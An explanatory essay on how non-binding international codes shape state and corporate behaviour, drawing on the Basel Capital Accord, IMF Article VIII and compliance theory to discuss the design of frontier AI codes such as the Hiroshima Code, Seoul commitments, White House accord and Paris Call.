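# How non-binding international codes change what states and firms do, and how to design one for frontier AI

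## What non-binding codes are, and which ones cover frontier AI

A non-binding international code is a text that sets out how states or companies should behave and that no court can enforce. Lawyers call such codes soft law. Governments have adopted them on subjects including the treatment of prisoners, bank capital, nuclear exports and the conduct of multinational companies. Since 2023 they have added several on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some codes have changed what governments and companies do, while others have gained signatories but had little effect. Lawyers and political scientists have studied why for decades, mostly in fields far from AI.

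The texts go by many names, including code of conduct, guidelines, principles, commitments and declaration. The name does not change a text's legal status. The international lawyer Dinah Shelton explains in *Soft Law* (2008) that a UN General Assembly resolution remains a recommendation whether the Assembly calls it a declaration, a charter or a set of guidelines. But the title can signal importance. In 1962, UN lawyers advised that "declaration" suited rare occasions and principles of lasting importance. A state or company that publicly accepts a code is called a signatory, even if there was no signing ceremony.

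### Soft law beside treaties and statutes

A treaty is an agreement between states that binds them under international law. It usually has clauses on ratification (each state's formal consent) and on when it enters into force. A statute is a law that a national legislature passes and that the country's courts and regulators enforce against people and companies. Soft law is neither a treaty nor a statute, and it has no generally accepted definition. Shelton says the term usually covers any written international instrument, other than a treaty, that contains principles, standards or other statements of expected behaviour. States treat such a text as a political commitment, so breaking it has political rather than legal consequences.

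The line between binding and non-binding commitments is harder to draw in practice than in theory. A government that recalls its ambassador or cuts off aid may be punishing a breach of law or showing displeasure at a policy, and the act looks the same either way. Shelton considers "soft law" a misnomer, since a text that does not bind is not law, but uses the term for convenience. Scholars also disagree about whether bindingness is a yes-or-no matter or a continuum from legal obligation to complete freedom of action.

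*The Concept of Legalization* (2000), by Kenneth Abbott, Robert Keohane, Andrew Moravcsik, Anne-Marie Slaughter and Duncan Snidal, is the best-known account of that continuum. It places every rule on three dimensions. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds the parties, so that their conduct is open to judgement under the general rules and procedures of law. Precision is how unambiguously the rule defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation is how much authority the parties have given a third party, such as a court or a secretariat, to interpret and apply the rule, to settle disputes about it and perhaps to make further rules.

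Obligation, precision and delegation can each vary from low to high independently of the others. In this scheme, hard law is high on all three, and law becomes softer as soon as any one weakens, so a binding treaty full of vague clauses is already somewhat soft. Shelton's usage is narrower and depends only on obligation. It is more useful for AI codes because it lets drafters choose the levels of precision and delegation.

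A non-binding text can be more precise than a binding one. In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from the major economies, agreed that international banks should hold capital worth at least 8 per cent of their risk-weighted assets (loans and other holdings, with riskier ones counted more heavily). The committee's agreements have no legal force, but anyone with a bank's balance sheet can compute whether it meets the figure. By contrast, Article 8(j) of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty, binds every party to respect the traditional knowledge of indigenous and local communities, but only "as far as possible and as appropriate" and subject to the party's own legislation. Shelton describes the provision as ambiguous and close to contradictory. The parties later drafted the non-binding Bonn Guidelines to help with what the binding text had left unresolved.

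Whether an agreement is supervised also need not depend on whether it is binding. Agenda 21, the action plan that governments adopted at the 1992 Rio conference on environment and development, was non-binding, but a UN Commission on Sustainable Development supervised how states carried it out. The Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, in which the parties renounced war as an instrument of national policy, was a binding treaty, but it had three short articles, no definition of war and no body to monitor compliance.

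### Why governments choose texts that do not bind

A treaty can also be precise and supervised, so a government needs some other reason to give up legal force. Abbott and Snidal, in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), argued that states do so because binding agreements take work to negotiate, reduce sovereignty, and risk committing states to rules whose effects nobody can yet foresee.

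Speed is the most obvious of these. Treaties are slow because governments negotiate them knowing that a tribunal may later interpret every clause, and many governments then need their parliament's approval. Multilateral treaties typically take decades, according to *Influence of soft law grows in international governance* (Guruparan, 2021). The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, began its Hiroshima process on AI in May 2023 and had a code of conduct by the end of October. A voluntary American accord in 2026 was faster still. President Donald Trump announced on the afternoon of 29 September that AI executives had signed it at the White House, but nobody had yet released the details, so its scope and enforcement were unclear (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Trump posted the text on social media late that day,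 according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

Sovereignty is a bigger concern, because a treaty takes some decisions out of a government's hands. The concern grows when an outside body can rule on national conduct. Abbott and Snidal expected the most resistance where a rule affects national security or a state's control over its own society and economy, and frontier AI affects all of these. Domestic politics can also favor a non-binding code. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the American accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes and Congress is deadlocked over.

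Governments also hesitate to fix in law what they do not yet understand. On the day of the accord, House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that the AI principles and legislative proposals in an earlier House task force report had been "rendered obsolete", partly because the technology had advanced. A government that expects this to happen again will prefer a text it can replace easily. Andrew Guzman and Timothy Meyer argue in *International Soft Law* (2010) that when states doubt today's rule will suit tomorrow's conditions, a non-binding text lets some of them, usually the powerful ones, depart from it and shift everyone's expectations without a formal renegotiation. This flexibility mainly benefits the states that depart from the text.

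Non-binding codes can be revised very informally, in ways not open to a treaty's depositary, the office that keeps the treaty's authentic text. In November 2026 a group of governments and companies signed the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety and security. The French and Dutch copies, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), list "verification" among the areas where the signatories want immediate results. The word is missing from the same sentence in the Canadian copy, Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which adds that the statement is open to new endorsements and "is being updated".

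Guzman and Meyer offered another reason for choosing non-binding rules, which they called loss avoidance. Sanctions between states usually destroy value. A trade restriction, for example, harms the state that broke the rule more than it benefits anyone else. Binding rules attract heavier sanctions, so they deter more breaches, but each breach that still happens does more total harm to the parties. Suppose, for illustration, that a breach does harm of 10. Under a non-binding rule, the chance of a breach is 30 per cent and sanctions destroy a further 1, so the expected loss is 0.3 × 11 = 3.3. Under a treaty, the chance is 20 per cent and sanctions destroy a further 10, so the expected loss is 0.2 × 20 = 4. The parties are better off with the non-binding rule even though they break it more often.

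The result depends heavily on the size of the harm. If the harm rises from 10 to 100 and nothing else changes, the expected loss is 30.3 with the soft rule and 22 with the treaty. This reasoning supports soft law for disputes where the harm is moderate. It gives weaker support for leaving the gravest AI risks to voluntary codes, and the Paris Call lists loss of control over AI systems among the risks of concern.

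States can also use soft law to avoid legal obligations on important subjects, as Guruparan points out, and informal rule-making can leave international rules fragmented. When a government signs a code, it is hard to tell whether it chose one because it wants to learn first or because it wants to do nothing.

### When the conduct belongs to a company

Most of this theory is about states, while the codes on frontier AI are largely about companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train models, test them and decide whether to release them. Shelton notes that treaties rarely impose direct obligations on anyone except states, whereas soft law can address companies directly.

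A company's promise differs from a state's in several ways. A company, unlike a state, is subject to a government, which can turn a voluntary practice into a legal duty if it has the votes. National law may also give a promise some force that the company did not intend, for instance where it tells customers or investors one thing and does another. A company's rivals may gain by not signing. Companies also change hands. xAI signed the Seoul commitments of 2024 as an independent company, but NPR reported that it was part of SpaceX by the time its founder, Elon Musk, signed the White House accord. A company also knows far more about its own models than any government does. After the White House meeting, Trump said of the models, "They're very complex," to explain why outsiders find it hard to get into them.

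An international code can reach a company directly or indirectly. In the direct case, the company signs the code itself, which is quick and works across borders but leaves out every developer that declines. In the indirect case, governments accept the code and apply it to companies in their territory through statutes, purchasing rules or an office that hears complaints. This can cover companies that would never have signed, if the government acts.

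The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a non-binding text from 2011, worked indirectly, through national laws. They describe the checks companies should make for human rights abuses in their operations and supply chains. According to Guruparan, many companies were slow to respond, and this, together with revulsion at reports of serious abuses, led some governments to write parts of the checks into law. France did so in 2017, and Germany passed a supply-chain statute in 2021 that took effect in 2023.

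The Paris Call combines both routes in one document. Developers that signed it commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to have ways of shutting models down, including during training and internal use. Governments commit to provide confidential channels for whistleblowers. One clause joins the two routes by committing all signatories to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have set or recognised. How much that clause requires of a company depends on its government's standards.

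### The codes in force

The table lists the main codes relevant to frontier AI developers, in date order. It includes the White House accord, a national text, because the companies that signed it are the ones the international codes address. It also includes the Dumfries House Principles, which the Ditchley Foundation, a private British foundation, launched after King Charles III convened a meeting of AI leaders in Scotland. *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (Ditchley Foundation, 2026) names contributors but no signatories. The OECD, which appears twice in the table, is an intergovernmental organisation of mostly high-income democracies.

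| Code | Date | Sponsor | Who signed | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, with guidance on AI | 1976, last revised 2023; AI guidance 2026 | OECD | About fifty governments; companies do not sign | A complaint to a National Contact Point, a government office that offers mediation and publishes a statement |
| Hiroshima Code of Conduct | October 2023 | G7 | G7 governments endorsed it; companies take part by reporting through the OECD | None stated |
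| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024 | United Kingdom and South Korea | 16 companies at first, later 20 | None stated |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | July 2025 | European Commission | More than twenty companies, among them Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI | None under the code itself; the Commission can fine breaches of the AI Act, the statute behind it |
| New Delhi commitments | February 2026 | India | International and Indian AI developers | None stated |
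| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (the White House accord) | September 2026 | White House | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | No enforcement mechanism announced; "morally binding", in Trump's words |
| Paris Call for AI safety and security | November 2026 | France | Governments and companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI | None stated |
| Dumfries House Principles | December 2026 | Ditchley Foundation | No signatories named | None; the aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system" |

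It can be unclear even who signed a code, because official lists differ. Government.nl lists nine states for the Paris Call, including Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The Canadian Prime Minister's page lists six states and omits those three, but it includes the Japanese developer Sakana AI and four civil society groups that are not on the Dutch page. Neither page lists Google, Meta or xAI, which had all signed the White House accord six weeks earlier.

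## Why a state or firm would keep a promise that no court enforces

A signatory that breaks a non-binding code faces no court, but it may still lose something. Whether it keeps its promise depends on how that loss compares with the cost of complying. In symbols, a signatory complies when

c < pL + B

where c is the cost of complying, p is the chance that somebody notices a breach, L is the loss that follows if they do, and B is the benefit of membership that the signatory can enjoy only by complying.

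The numbers in this example are invented. An AI developer has promised to test each new model for dangerous abilities before release, and the tests and the delay cost it 40 (c = 40). Outsiders have a 20 per cent chance of noticing a breach (p = 0.2), the developer loses 100 in business and goodwill if they do (L = 100), and membership is worth 5 (B = 5). The right-hand side is 0.2 × 100 + 5 = 25, which is less than 40, so the developer skips the tests. If an outside audit raises p to 0.4, the right-hand side becomes 45 and the developer complies.

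If the developer's rivals skip their tests, the developer loses customers as well as time by delaying, and c rises to 90. It then breaches again despite the audit. It would comply only if the auditors caught more than 85 per cent of breaches or L rose above 212.5.

With p at 0.4, the same code therefore has two stable outcomes. If every developer tests, testing costs each one 40 and none gains by stopping. If no developer tests, starting alone would cost a developer 90, so none starts. Each developer's choice depends on whether it expects its rivals to test, so reports and audits can help by reassuring competitors as well as by catching breaches.

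Whether signatories keep a promise also depends on who stays outside the code, as Google, Meta and xAI seem to have done with the Paris Call. Signatories can still keep a promise to publish a document, because doing so is a small burden whatever rivals do, but they are less likely to keep one that might delay a release.

B is easy to overestimate. Good publicity that a company gains by signing, and keeps whatever it does afterwards, does not count towards B, because it gives the company a reason to sign but no extra reason to comply.

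### What can make compliance worth the cost

Some promises are easy to keep because everyone gains from doing the same thing. If AI developers agreed on one format for reporting accidents, each would want to use the format that the others used. In *Compliance with International Agreements* (1998), a review of research on treaties and similar agreements, the political scientist Beth Simmons describes how institutions can supply a focal point, a solution that each party expects the others to choose. Such coordination works when no party does better by departing from the common choice. It doesn't give a developer a reason to hold back a profitable model, because the developer does better when its rivals hold back and it doesn't.

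Reciprocity may restrain a party that would gain by breaking its promise, because the others will stop complying if it does. This requires that the parties deal with each other repeatedly and can see each other's conduct. It is easiest in a small group, and Simmons gives the European Union and the large members of the World Trade Organization as examples. The response must also hurt the party that broke the promise, which is difficult to arrange under a safety code. If one developer skips its tests and a rival responds by skipping its own, the public bears much of the extra risk. Rivals would do better to withhold something the offender values, such as shared information about attacks on models.

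Theories that treat agreements as tools for solving common problems rely most on reputation. A government gives up a gain today because other governments would trust it less later if it broke its promise. For that to happen, they must learn of the breach, blame the government for it, and care about it when they next choose a partner. The same holds for companies, so a developer known for breaking safety promises loses little if its customers choose only on price and performance.

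Market pressure works only under stricter conditions. Investors, customers or trading partners must be able to observe compliance and must expect to lose money by dealing with someone who doesn't comply. A bank that lends to another bank meets both conditions if the borrower publishes reliable accounts. Someone who buys an AI writing tool has much less reason to ask whether its developer tested whether it could help someone make biological weapons, since the buyer would bear only a tiny part of the harm.

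A code can also strengthen people inside a country or company who already wanted what it recommends. Governments sometimes use an international commitment to overcome domestic opposition, and politicians may find a concession easier to defend when an outside authority has called for it. In a company, a safety team could cite a public commitment when managers want to release a model early. This works only if such people exist and have enough standing to be heard, and if the text is clear enough that quoting it helps settle the argument.

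Some signatories want to comply but lack the knowledge or the staff. Training, money and shared methods lower c for them. Even a government that took no part in writing a standard may welcome it as ready-made guidance, because designing its own rules is daunting and expensive, as Jones and Zeitz note about bank regulation. This help won't change the behavior of a signatory that can comply but prefers not to.

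Finally, companies may keep a voluntary promise to avoid a stricter law. They must believe that lawmakers are able and willing to act, and that good conduct now would make a law less likely. The threat of a US federal law was weak when AI companies signed the White House accord, because Congress was deadlocked. In the EU, the AI Act is already law, so a company that ignores the Code of Practice must still comply with the Act.

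### Honest failure or deliberate breach

Scholars disagree about how often signatories break their promises on purpose. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued that states generally tend to keep their agreements. They offered this as a working assumption and conceded that nobody could prove it with statistics. They pointed out that governments don't keep recalculating the costs and benefits of every rule. Officials follow a rule once they have one, and anyone who proposes openly violating it has a lot of persuading to do. Governments also shape agreements to fit their interests, and long negotiations can change what they think those interests are. They also feel a duty to comply, because treaties are law.

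Scholars call this view managerial. It attributes most breaches to ambiguous texts, governments' limited capacity, and social or economic changes that governments can't control, rather than to deliberate choice. Its remedies are better ways to settle disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each party is doing. Chayes and Chayes thought sanctions were costly and hard to organise, and doubted that they worked.

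Their argument is about treaties, and only part of it applies to codes. A non-binding code isn't law, so the duty to obey the law doesn't apply. Habit may still help if a company writes a code's requirements into its release procedure, so that skipping a test requires a special decision. Negotiation probably has a weaker effect, because governments negotiate AI codes quickly. Governments adopted the Vienna Convention eight years after the first international conference on stratospheric ozone, whereas the G7 produced the Hiroshima Code in under six months.

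Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) gave the main reply in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*. They accepted that states generally complied, but thought this was largely because states signed agreements that required little of them. More ambitious agreements create more temptation to cheat, and so need stronger enforcement.

In one model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them. Both gain if both cut, but each gains more by cheating while the other complies. A country that catches the other cheating can punish it by raising its own tariffs for a while. The threat of two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a tariff cut of 5 per cent. The deepest cut that any threat can sustain is about 37 per cent, and only if the punishment would be permanent. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, including how much each country values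 future trade. But wherever there is this kind of temptation to cheat, a more demanding promise needs a larger penalty. The cheat must lose at least as much from the penalty as it gained by cheating, however much harm it did to others.

Downs and colleagues also gave examples of breaches that confusion could not easily explain. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s limited the size of warships. Japan's cruiser *Atago* and an Italian cruiser each exceeded their announced size by 20 per cent. The United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to the ones it knew of or suspected.

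Both camps value transparency, but for different reasons. Chayes and Chayes held that a high chance of discovery deters cheating even without sanctions. Downs and colleagues thought that discovery matters mainly because of the reaction it provokes. The compliance condition supports Downs and colleagues, because p is multiplied by L, so raising p has no effect if L is zero.

Frontier AI codes are probably open to both kinds of failure. When there is no settled method for measuring a risk, people can honestly disagree about what a vague clause on it requires. But the largest developers have money and engineers, so if one skips a test it knows how to run, commercial pressure is a more likely explanation than lack of capacity.

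### The Basel Capital Accord

The Basel Capital Accord of 1988 is a useful test of these ideas because it had no legal force, spread to most of the world's banking systems, and dealt with bank capital, which economists could measure. Capital, mainly shareholders' money, absorbs a bank's losses before depositors lose anything. It is also expensive, so a country that demands more of it may put its own banks at a disadvantage against foreign ones. Bank regulators therefore faced much the same problem as the AI developer whose rivals skip their tests.

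In its own history, the Basel Committee traces the accord to the early 1980s, when a debt crisis in Latin America added to regulators' worries that the large international banks were letting their capital run down. The decisive move came from outside the committee in January 1987, when the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England announced that they would set common capital requirements, including a shared definition of capital and a system for weighting assets by risk.

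Simmons (2001) reports in *The International Politics of Harmonization* that, by some accounts, Japan, Germany and France accepted the Anglo-American scheme with minor changes because they feared their banks might otherwise fall short of the standards in New York and London. The committee published a draft for comment in December 1987 and the final text in July 1988. Its members, the central banks and supervisors of the Group of Ten (G-10) industrial countries, agreed to apply the rules at home by the end of 1992.

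To check whether it met the 8 per cent minimum, a bank counted a home loan at half its value, for example, and an ordinary company loan at full value. A bank with 100 in each had risk-weighted assets of 150 and needed capital of 12, at least half of it in equity and published reserves. According to the Basel Committee's *Outcome of the consultative process on proposals for international convergence*, a July 1988 note for editors, banks broadly welcomed the plan. The committee rejected suggestions that would have weakened the definition of capital. It also recorded that one member country still wanted a stricter definition, so the members reached agreement without every one of them getting the text it preferred.

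**Why other countries adopted the accord.** The Basel accord was written for internationally active banks in the G-10 countries, but around 100 countries eventually adopted it. Quillin notes that it spread without an enforcement mechanism or a systematic political campaign. Simmons's explanation is that a bank can't easily see how sound another bank is, so a recognised capital standard serves as a signal. The head of Australia's central bank said in 1995 that banks in countries that did not follow the accord risked "being perceived as somewhat inferior institutions". Adoption could also help a country's banks enter the markets of committee members. Jones and Zeitz add that countries adopted it partly because the World Bank and the IMF encouraged them to, and because a regulator who had followed international practice was safer from blame if a crisis came.

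Ho (2002), in *Compliance with International Soft Law*, tested such explanations on 107 countries. Market forces explained part of the variation in which countries implemented the accord. Democracies were consistently more likely to implement it, and some evidence linked corruption and divided government to less implementation. Countries that had been through a banking crisis were less likely to implement it, which counts against the idea that governments had simply learned from their own crises. Chey (2007), in *Do markets enhance convergence on international standards?*, disputed the market explanation for South Korea and Taiwan.

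In September 1993 the committee stated that the G-10's international banks were meeting the minimum capital requirement. Jackson, Furfine and colleagues' review of more than 130 papers, *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour* (1999), gives national averages for bank capital in the G-10 countries at three dates.

| Capital as a percentage of risk-weighted assets | 1988 | 1992 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
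| Average across countries | 9.3 | 9.6 | 11.2 |
| Lowest country | 6.8 | 8.8 | 9.2 |
| Highest country | 11.9 | 11.5 | 13.8 |

By the 1992 deadline, the lowest national average had risen from well below 8 per cent to above it, while the overall average had barely moved. This would be expected if the minimum mainly affected countries that started below or near it. Most of the rise in the overall average came after the deadline, so the accord is a less obvious explanation for it. Banks mostly raised their ratios by adding capital; in 70 of 96 cases, each covering one country in one year, capital and risk-weighted assets both grew.

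The accord may not have caused the increase, because investors were also pressing banks to hold more capital, and British and American supervisors set some requirements above the Basel minimum. Researchers tried to identify the cause by comparing banks with low and adequate capital. Among 94 British banks, Ediz, Michael and Perraudin found that those near their required minimum raised their ratios by 0.44 percentage points more per quarter than banks with adequate capital. Rime found a similar but very small effect among 154 Swiss banks. Aggarwal and Jacques found that undercapitalised American banks raised their ratios by 2 to 8 percentage points more per year than well-capitalised ones, but those banks were subject to a 1991 statute that forced supervisors to act when a bank's capital fell too low.

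Jackson and colleagues concluded that no study had shown conclusively that capital requirements made banks hold more capital than they otherwise would. They found broad agreement that weak banks rebuilt their capital faster than strong ones. They also thought a clear, actively enforced standard might make it easier for investors to put pressure on weak banks. If so, the effects of regulation and market pressure partly overlap.

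Banks also learned to comply on paper, raising the ratio without becoming safer. The simplest method was to replace good company loans with riskier ones that carried the same weight and paid more interest. Another was to sell loans to a separate company while keeping most of the risk. In an example from Jackson and colleagues, a bank with loans of $200 and a capital ratio of 12 per cent sells $42 of its loans to such a company, lends it $2 and agrees to take the first losses. The bank's ratio rises to 13.9 per cent, although investors have taken on very little of the risk. By March 1998 the ten largest American banking groups had about $200 billion of non-mortgage loans in such arrangements, though they often had other reasons for using them.

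Governments could also help banks comply on paper. Chey (2006), in *Compliance with international regulatory regimes*, studied Japan, South Korea and Taiwan from 1988 to 2003. All three met the accord's explicit rules for most of the period. Chey judged Japan's compliance cosmetic throughout, meaning that regulators let banks follow the letter of the accord but not its purpose. South Korea and Taiwan also complied cosmetically for much of the time, but Taiwan came close to the accord's purpose in the early 1990s, and South Korea did so in the late 1990s and early 2000s.

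Chey's later book, *International Harmonization of Financial Regulation?*, blames the gap between formal and real compliance in these countries on regulatory forbearance, in which supervisors are lenient with weak banks. Market pressure helped to produce formal compliance, but real compliance required domestic regulators with enough independence and capacity to deal with banks that failed. Outside bodies may not expose this gap. Walter (2004), in *When do governments implement voluntary codes and standards?*, doubted that the international institutions involved had a strong interest in revealing how far East Asian countries fell short.

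### Where frontier AI resembles banking and where it doesn't

Basel had a small group of powerful countries at its centre. So much international banking passed through New York and London that American and British regulators could change everyone else's options by acting together. Frontier AI is concentrated too. The six companies that signed the White House accord are all American. In both fields, a failure can spread across borders, so a leading government has reason to care about conduct elsewhere. Regulators in both also worry that strict rules at home will send business to foreign rivals.

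The differences between the Basel standards and most AI codes are larger than the similarities. The members of the Basel Committee already supervised banks, so once they agreed on the text, they could impose it on those banks. Most AI codes have no such backing. The EU's code comes closest, because of the AI Act.

AI codes also lack a single measure of safety comparable to the 8 per cent ratio for banks. That ratio was imperfect, but it let a supervisor in Seoul and an investor in London compare two banks using the same figure. Without such a number for frontier models, outsiders find it harder to notice a breach, so p is lower.

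Market pressure may also discourage compliance. Simmons argues that countries copy a leading regulator when its rules make their own companies look risky by comparison, as happened with bank capital. They have reason to diverge when a rule makes the business it forbids more profitable for those who still offer it, as economic sanctions do. Leading governments then have to apply political pressure, often through a body such as the Financial Action Task Force, which works against money laundering. AI commitments could face either kind of market pressure. A hospital or bank may prefer a developer with a good security record. But if most developers withhold a powerful but dangerous capability, customers who want it will pay more to a developer that still offers it.

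A numerical test for AI models would make breaches easier to see and let customers compare models. But developers could game it, probably faster than banks gamed the Basel rules. Basel's risk categories stayed broadly useful for some years before the largest banks found ways around them, while developers can train a new model to do well on a known test within months.

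## Measuring whether a code changed anything

An assessor might measure four things, which people often confuse. Output is what a signatory produces to fulfil the code, such as a published report. Compliance means that the signatory's conduct matches the text, whatever the reason. For example, a bank that already held 11 per cent capital in 1988 complied with the Basel accord without changing anything. Behavioural change is the difference between what the signatory does and what it would have done without the code. Reduced harm, such as fewer bank failures or fewer attacks carried out with AI, is the code's purpose.

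Each of these can occur without the next. A developer can publish a plan for safety tests and then skip them. It can run every test it promised, but only tests that it would have run anyway. It can add tests without making anyone safer if customers who want the risky product buy it from a rival. A signatory can also change its behaviour without fully keeping its promise. Suppose a developer promises to test all its models and tests 60 per cent of them, but would have tested only 20 per cent without the code. It has changed more than a developer that complied fully but had always tested everything.

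A compliance rate is hard to interpret by itself. In *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, Simmons (2010) discusses Ashley Leeds and Burcu Savun's finding that about 34 per cent of alliance treaties over two centuries ended in opportunistic violation. She could not say whether that was a lot, because it was unclear what to compare it with.

### High compliance with easy promises

Downs and colleagues thought that states mostly comply because they promise little, and illustrated the problem with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether budget cuts have harmed music teaching. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75 per cent less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. Orchestras in both districts make about the same small number of mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But her district's orchestras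 may have switched to easier music. Governments similarly choose their treaties, and they rarely spend years negotiating an agreement that they expect to break.

To correct for this, an assessor needs to know how difficult the promise was. Downs and colleagues called this the depth of cooperation, meaning how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe what states would have done, so Downs and colleagues suggested estimating it roughly, using either the position when the agreement was signed or a projection from the yearly changes before that.

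The choice between them can greatly change a code's measured depth. Suppose a developer tested 60 per cent of its models two years ago, 70 per cent last year and 80 per cent this year, and now signs a code that asks for 85 per cent. The code has a depth of 5 points when measured against the developer's current conduct. But the trend points to 90 per cent next year, so by that measure the code asks for less than the developer was going to do anyway.

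Downs and colleagues found little depth in many well-known treaties. The interim agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of intercontinental missile launchers at roughly the existing level. Its successor, SALT II, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Downs and colleagues also cited research suggesting that the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, mostly formalised cuts that polluters were already prepared to make.

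They admitted that some agreements did not fit their argument. The START treaty cut American and Soviet strategic warheads by about 40 per cent with little enforcement. But the Soviet Union then collapsed, so nobody can say what it would have built without the treaty. They also accepted that their argument would fail if few agreements involved a real temptation to cheat.

The Montreal Protocol may be a weaker example of a shallow agreement than some have thought. Benveniste, Moravcsik and Oppenheimer (2025) point out in *When Do Aspirational Goals Matter?* that in 1987 nobody knew how difficult or expensive it would be to halve CFC use in countries that had already stopped putting CFCs in aerosols. Five years later, the parties agreed to end CFC use by 1996. An agreement that looks shallow when governments sign it can be the start of a deeper one. This doesn't prove that the first text caused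 the later ones, because alarming new measurements of the ozone layer also came out in those years.

A promise can also become deeper when circumstances change. A developer that already tests every model gives up nothing by promising to continue. If a rival later releases a better product and managers want to skip the tests to catch up, keeping the promise means accepting a delay they would otherwise avoid. An assessor who measured depth only at signing would miss this change.

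### Did the promise change them, or did they sign because they had changed?

Signatories may differ from other states or companies before they sign, and an assessor can mistake that difference for an effect of the code. Political scientists argued over how to deal with this selection effect when studying Article VIII of the treaty that governs the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The article is binding, but the statistical problem is the same for a code.

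An IMF member that accepts Article VIII promises not to restrict ordinary international payments, such as those for imports. Members choose when to accept it and cannot later withdraw, but the IMF does not directly reward those that accept or punish those that don't. Beth Simmons collected yearly data on up to 133 members from 1967 to 1997. Signatories had restrictions in 26 per cent of their yearly observations, and non-signatories in 76 per cent.

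Much of that gap had other causes. After adjusting for economic conditions and other differences she could measure, Simmons found in *International Law and State Behavior* (2000) that signing made a country up to 27 points less likely to restrict payments. She argued that signing raised expectations in the markets, so a government that broke its commitment would damage its reputation.

Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, used the same data but looked closely at the years before signing. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent in roughly the last four years before they signed. The IMF generally encouraged members to remove their restrictions first. Even when they were still far from signing, the eventual signers had fewer restrictions than countries that never signed. Von Stein compared this to a drug trial in which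 patients decide whether to take the drug.

Researchers can adjust for economic growth or currency reserves, but they can't measure how strongly a government believes in open markets, which could lead it both to lift restrictions and to sign. Von Stein therefore built a model that jointly estimated which countries signed, which signatories restricted payments and which non-signatories did. The model allowed the unmeasured causes of signing to be related to the unmeasured causes of restricting payments. On this estimate, signing lowered the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country had lifted them, and by almost nothing after that. She concluded that Article VIII mainly screened for countries that would have complied anyway.

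Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen states and constrain them. A government that intends to comply is more likely to sign, and after signing it may try harder to comply when conditions worsen. They added that some countries may have lifted restrictions early because they planned to sign. If so, the treaty caused part of the fall from 70 to 31 per cent, and a study that starts counting at signature omits that part.

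They also disputed the statistics. One variable in von Stein's model predicted signing almost perfectly, which makes estimates from this type of model unreliable. When they removed only the adjustment for unmeasured causes from her model, the estimated effect in the first year rose only from 9.8 to 13.7 points. Most of the difference between her result and the original 27 points therefore came from other choices, especially how each model accounted for the passage of time.

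Simmons and Hopkins then tried a simpler method called matching. They took 66 countries that they could observe from four years before signing to the year after. For each, they looked for a country that had not signed but had the same four-year record of restrictions and a similar estimated chance of signing. To capture political will, they also compared the countries' openness to foreign capital and their membership of the world trade system. They found good matches for between 42 and 47 of the 66. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely than their matches to restrict payments, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 3.9 to 43.1.

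That interval is very wide, and matching cannot remove differences that nobody has measured. Restrictions among the matched signatories had also fallen only slightly before signing, from 70.5 to 65.9 per cent. Matching seems to have dropped many of the countries that had opened up early, which were von Stein's best evidence. The true effect remains uncertain, but both sides put it far below the raw gap of 50 points.

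The same caution applies to AI codes, since a developer that already plans to test its models has more reason to sign a promise to test them. Selection can also work the other way, as in some industry programmes whose members did worse than outsiders. A code probably constrains its signatories less than a treaty does, because it has neither the political difficulty of ratification nor the legal force that Simmons and Hopkins partly relied on.

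### Non-binding goals in environmental agreements

Evidence about texts without legal force is scarcer. Benveniste and colleagues searched 696 international environmental agreements on 73 issues for goals that were specific, ambitious and not legally binding, such as the Paris Agreement's aim of limiting global warming to 1.5°C. They found specific and ambitious goals in 204 agreements, but 111 of those also set binding targets for the same purpose, so nobody could tell whether the goals or the binding targets had worked. The remaining 93 agreements covered 18 issues, and eight issues were left after Benveniste and colleagues set aside the small and local ones.

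For each of the eight goals, the researchers asked whether governments had afterwards set up ways to measure progress and adopted costly policies they would not otherwise have adopted. If governments had not, the goal could not have had much effect. If they had, the researchers traced the history of the decision to see whether the goal could have played a part. This method gives an upper limit on how often goals worked, but it can't show that any particular goal did.

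Benveniste and colleagues found that some influence was possible in only two of eight cases, acid rain and the ozone layer. Governments made no costly change that fitted the goal on fisheries, plant pests, desertification, haze in Southeast Asia, or climate change before the Paris Agreement. Tanker owners did install expensive equipment to reduce oil discharges, but mainly because the United States threatened to require it of every tanker entering its ports.

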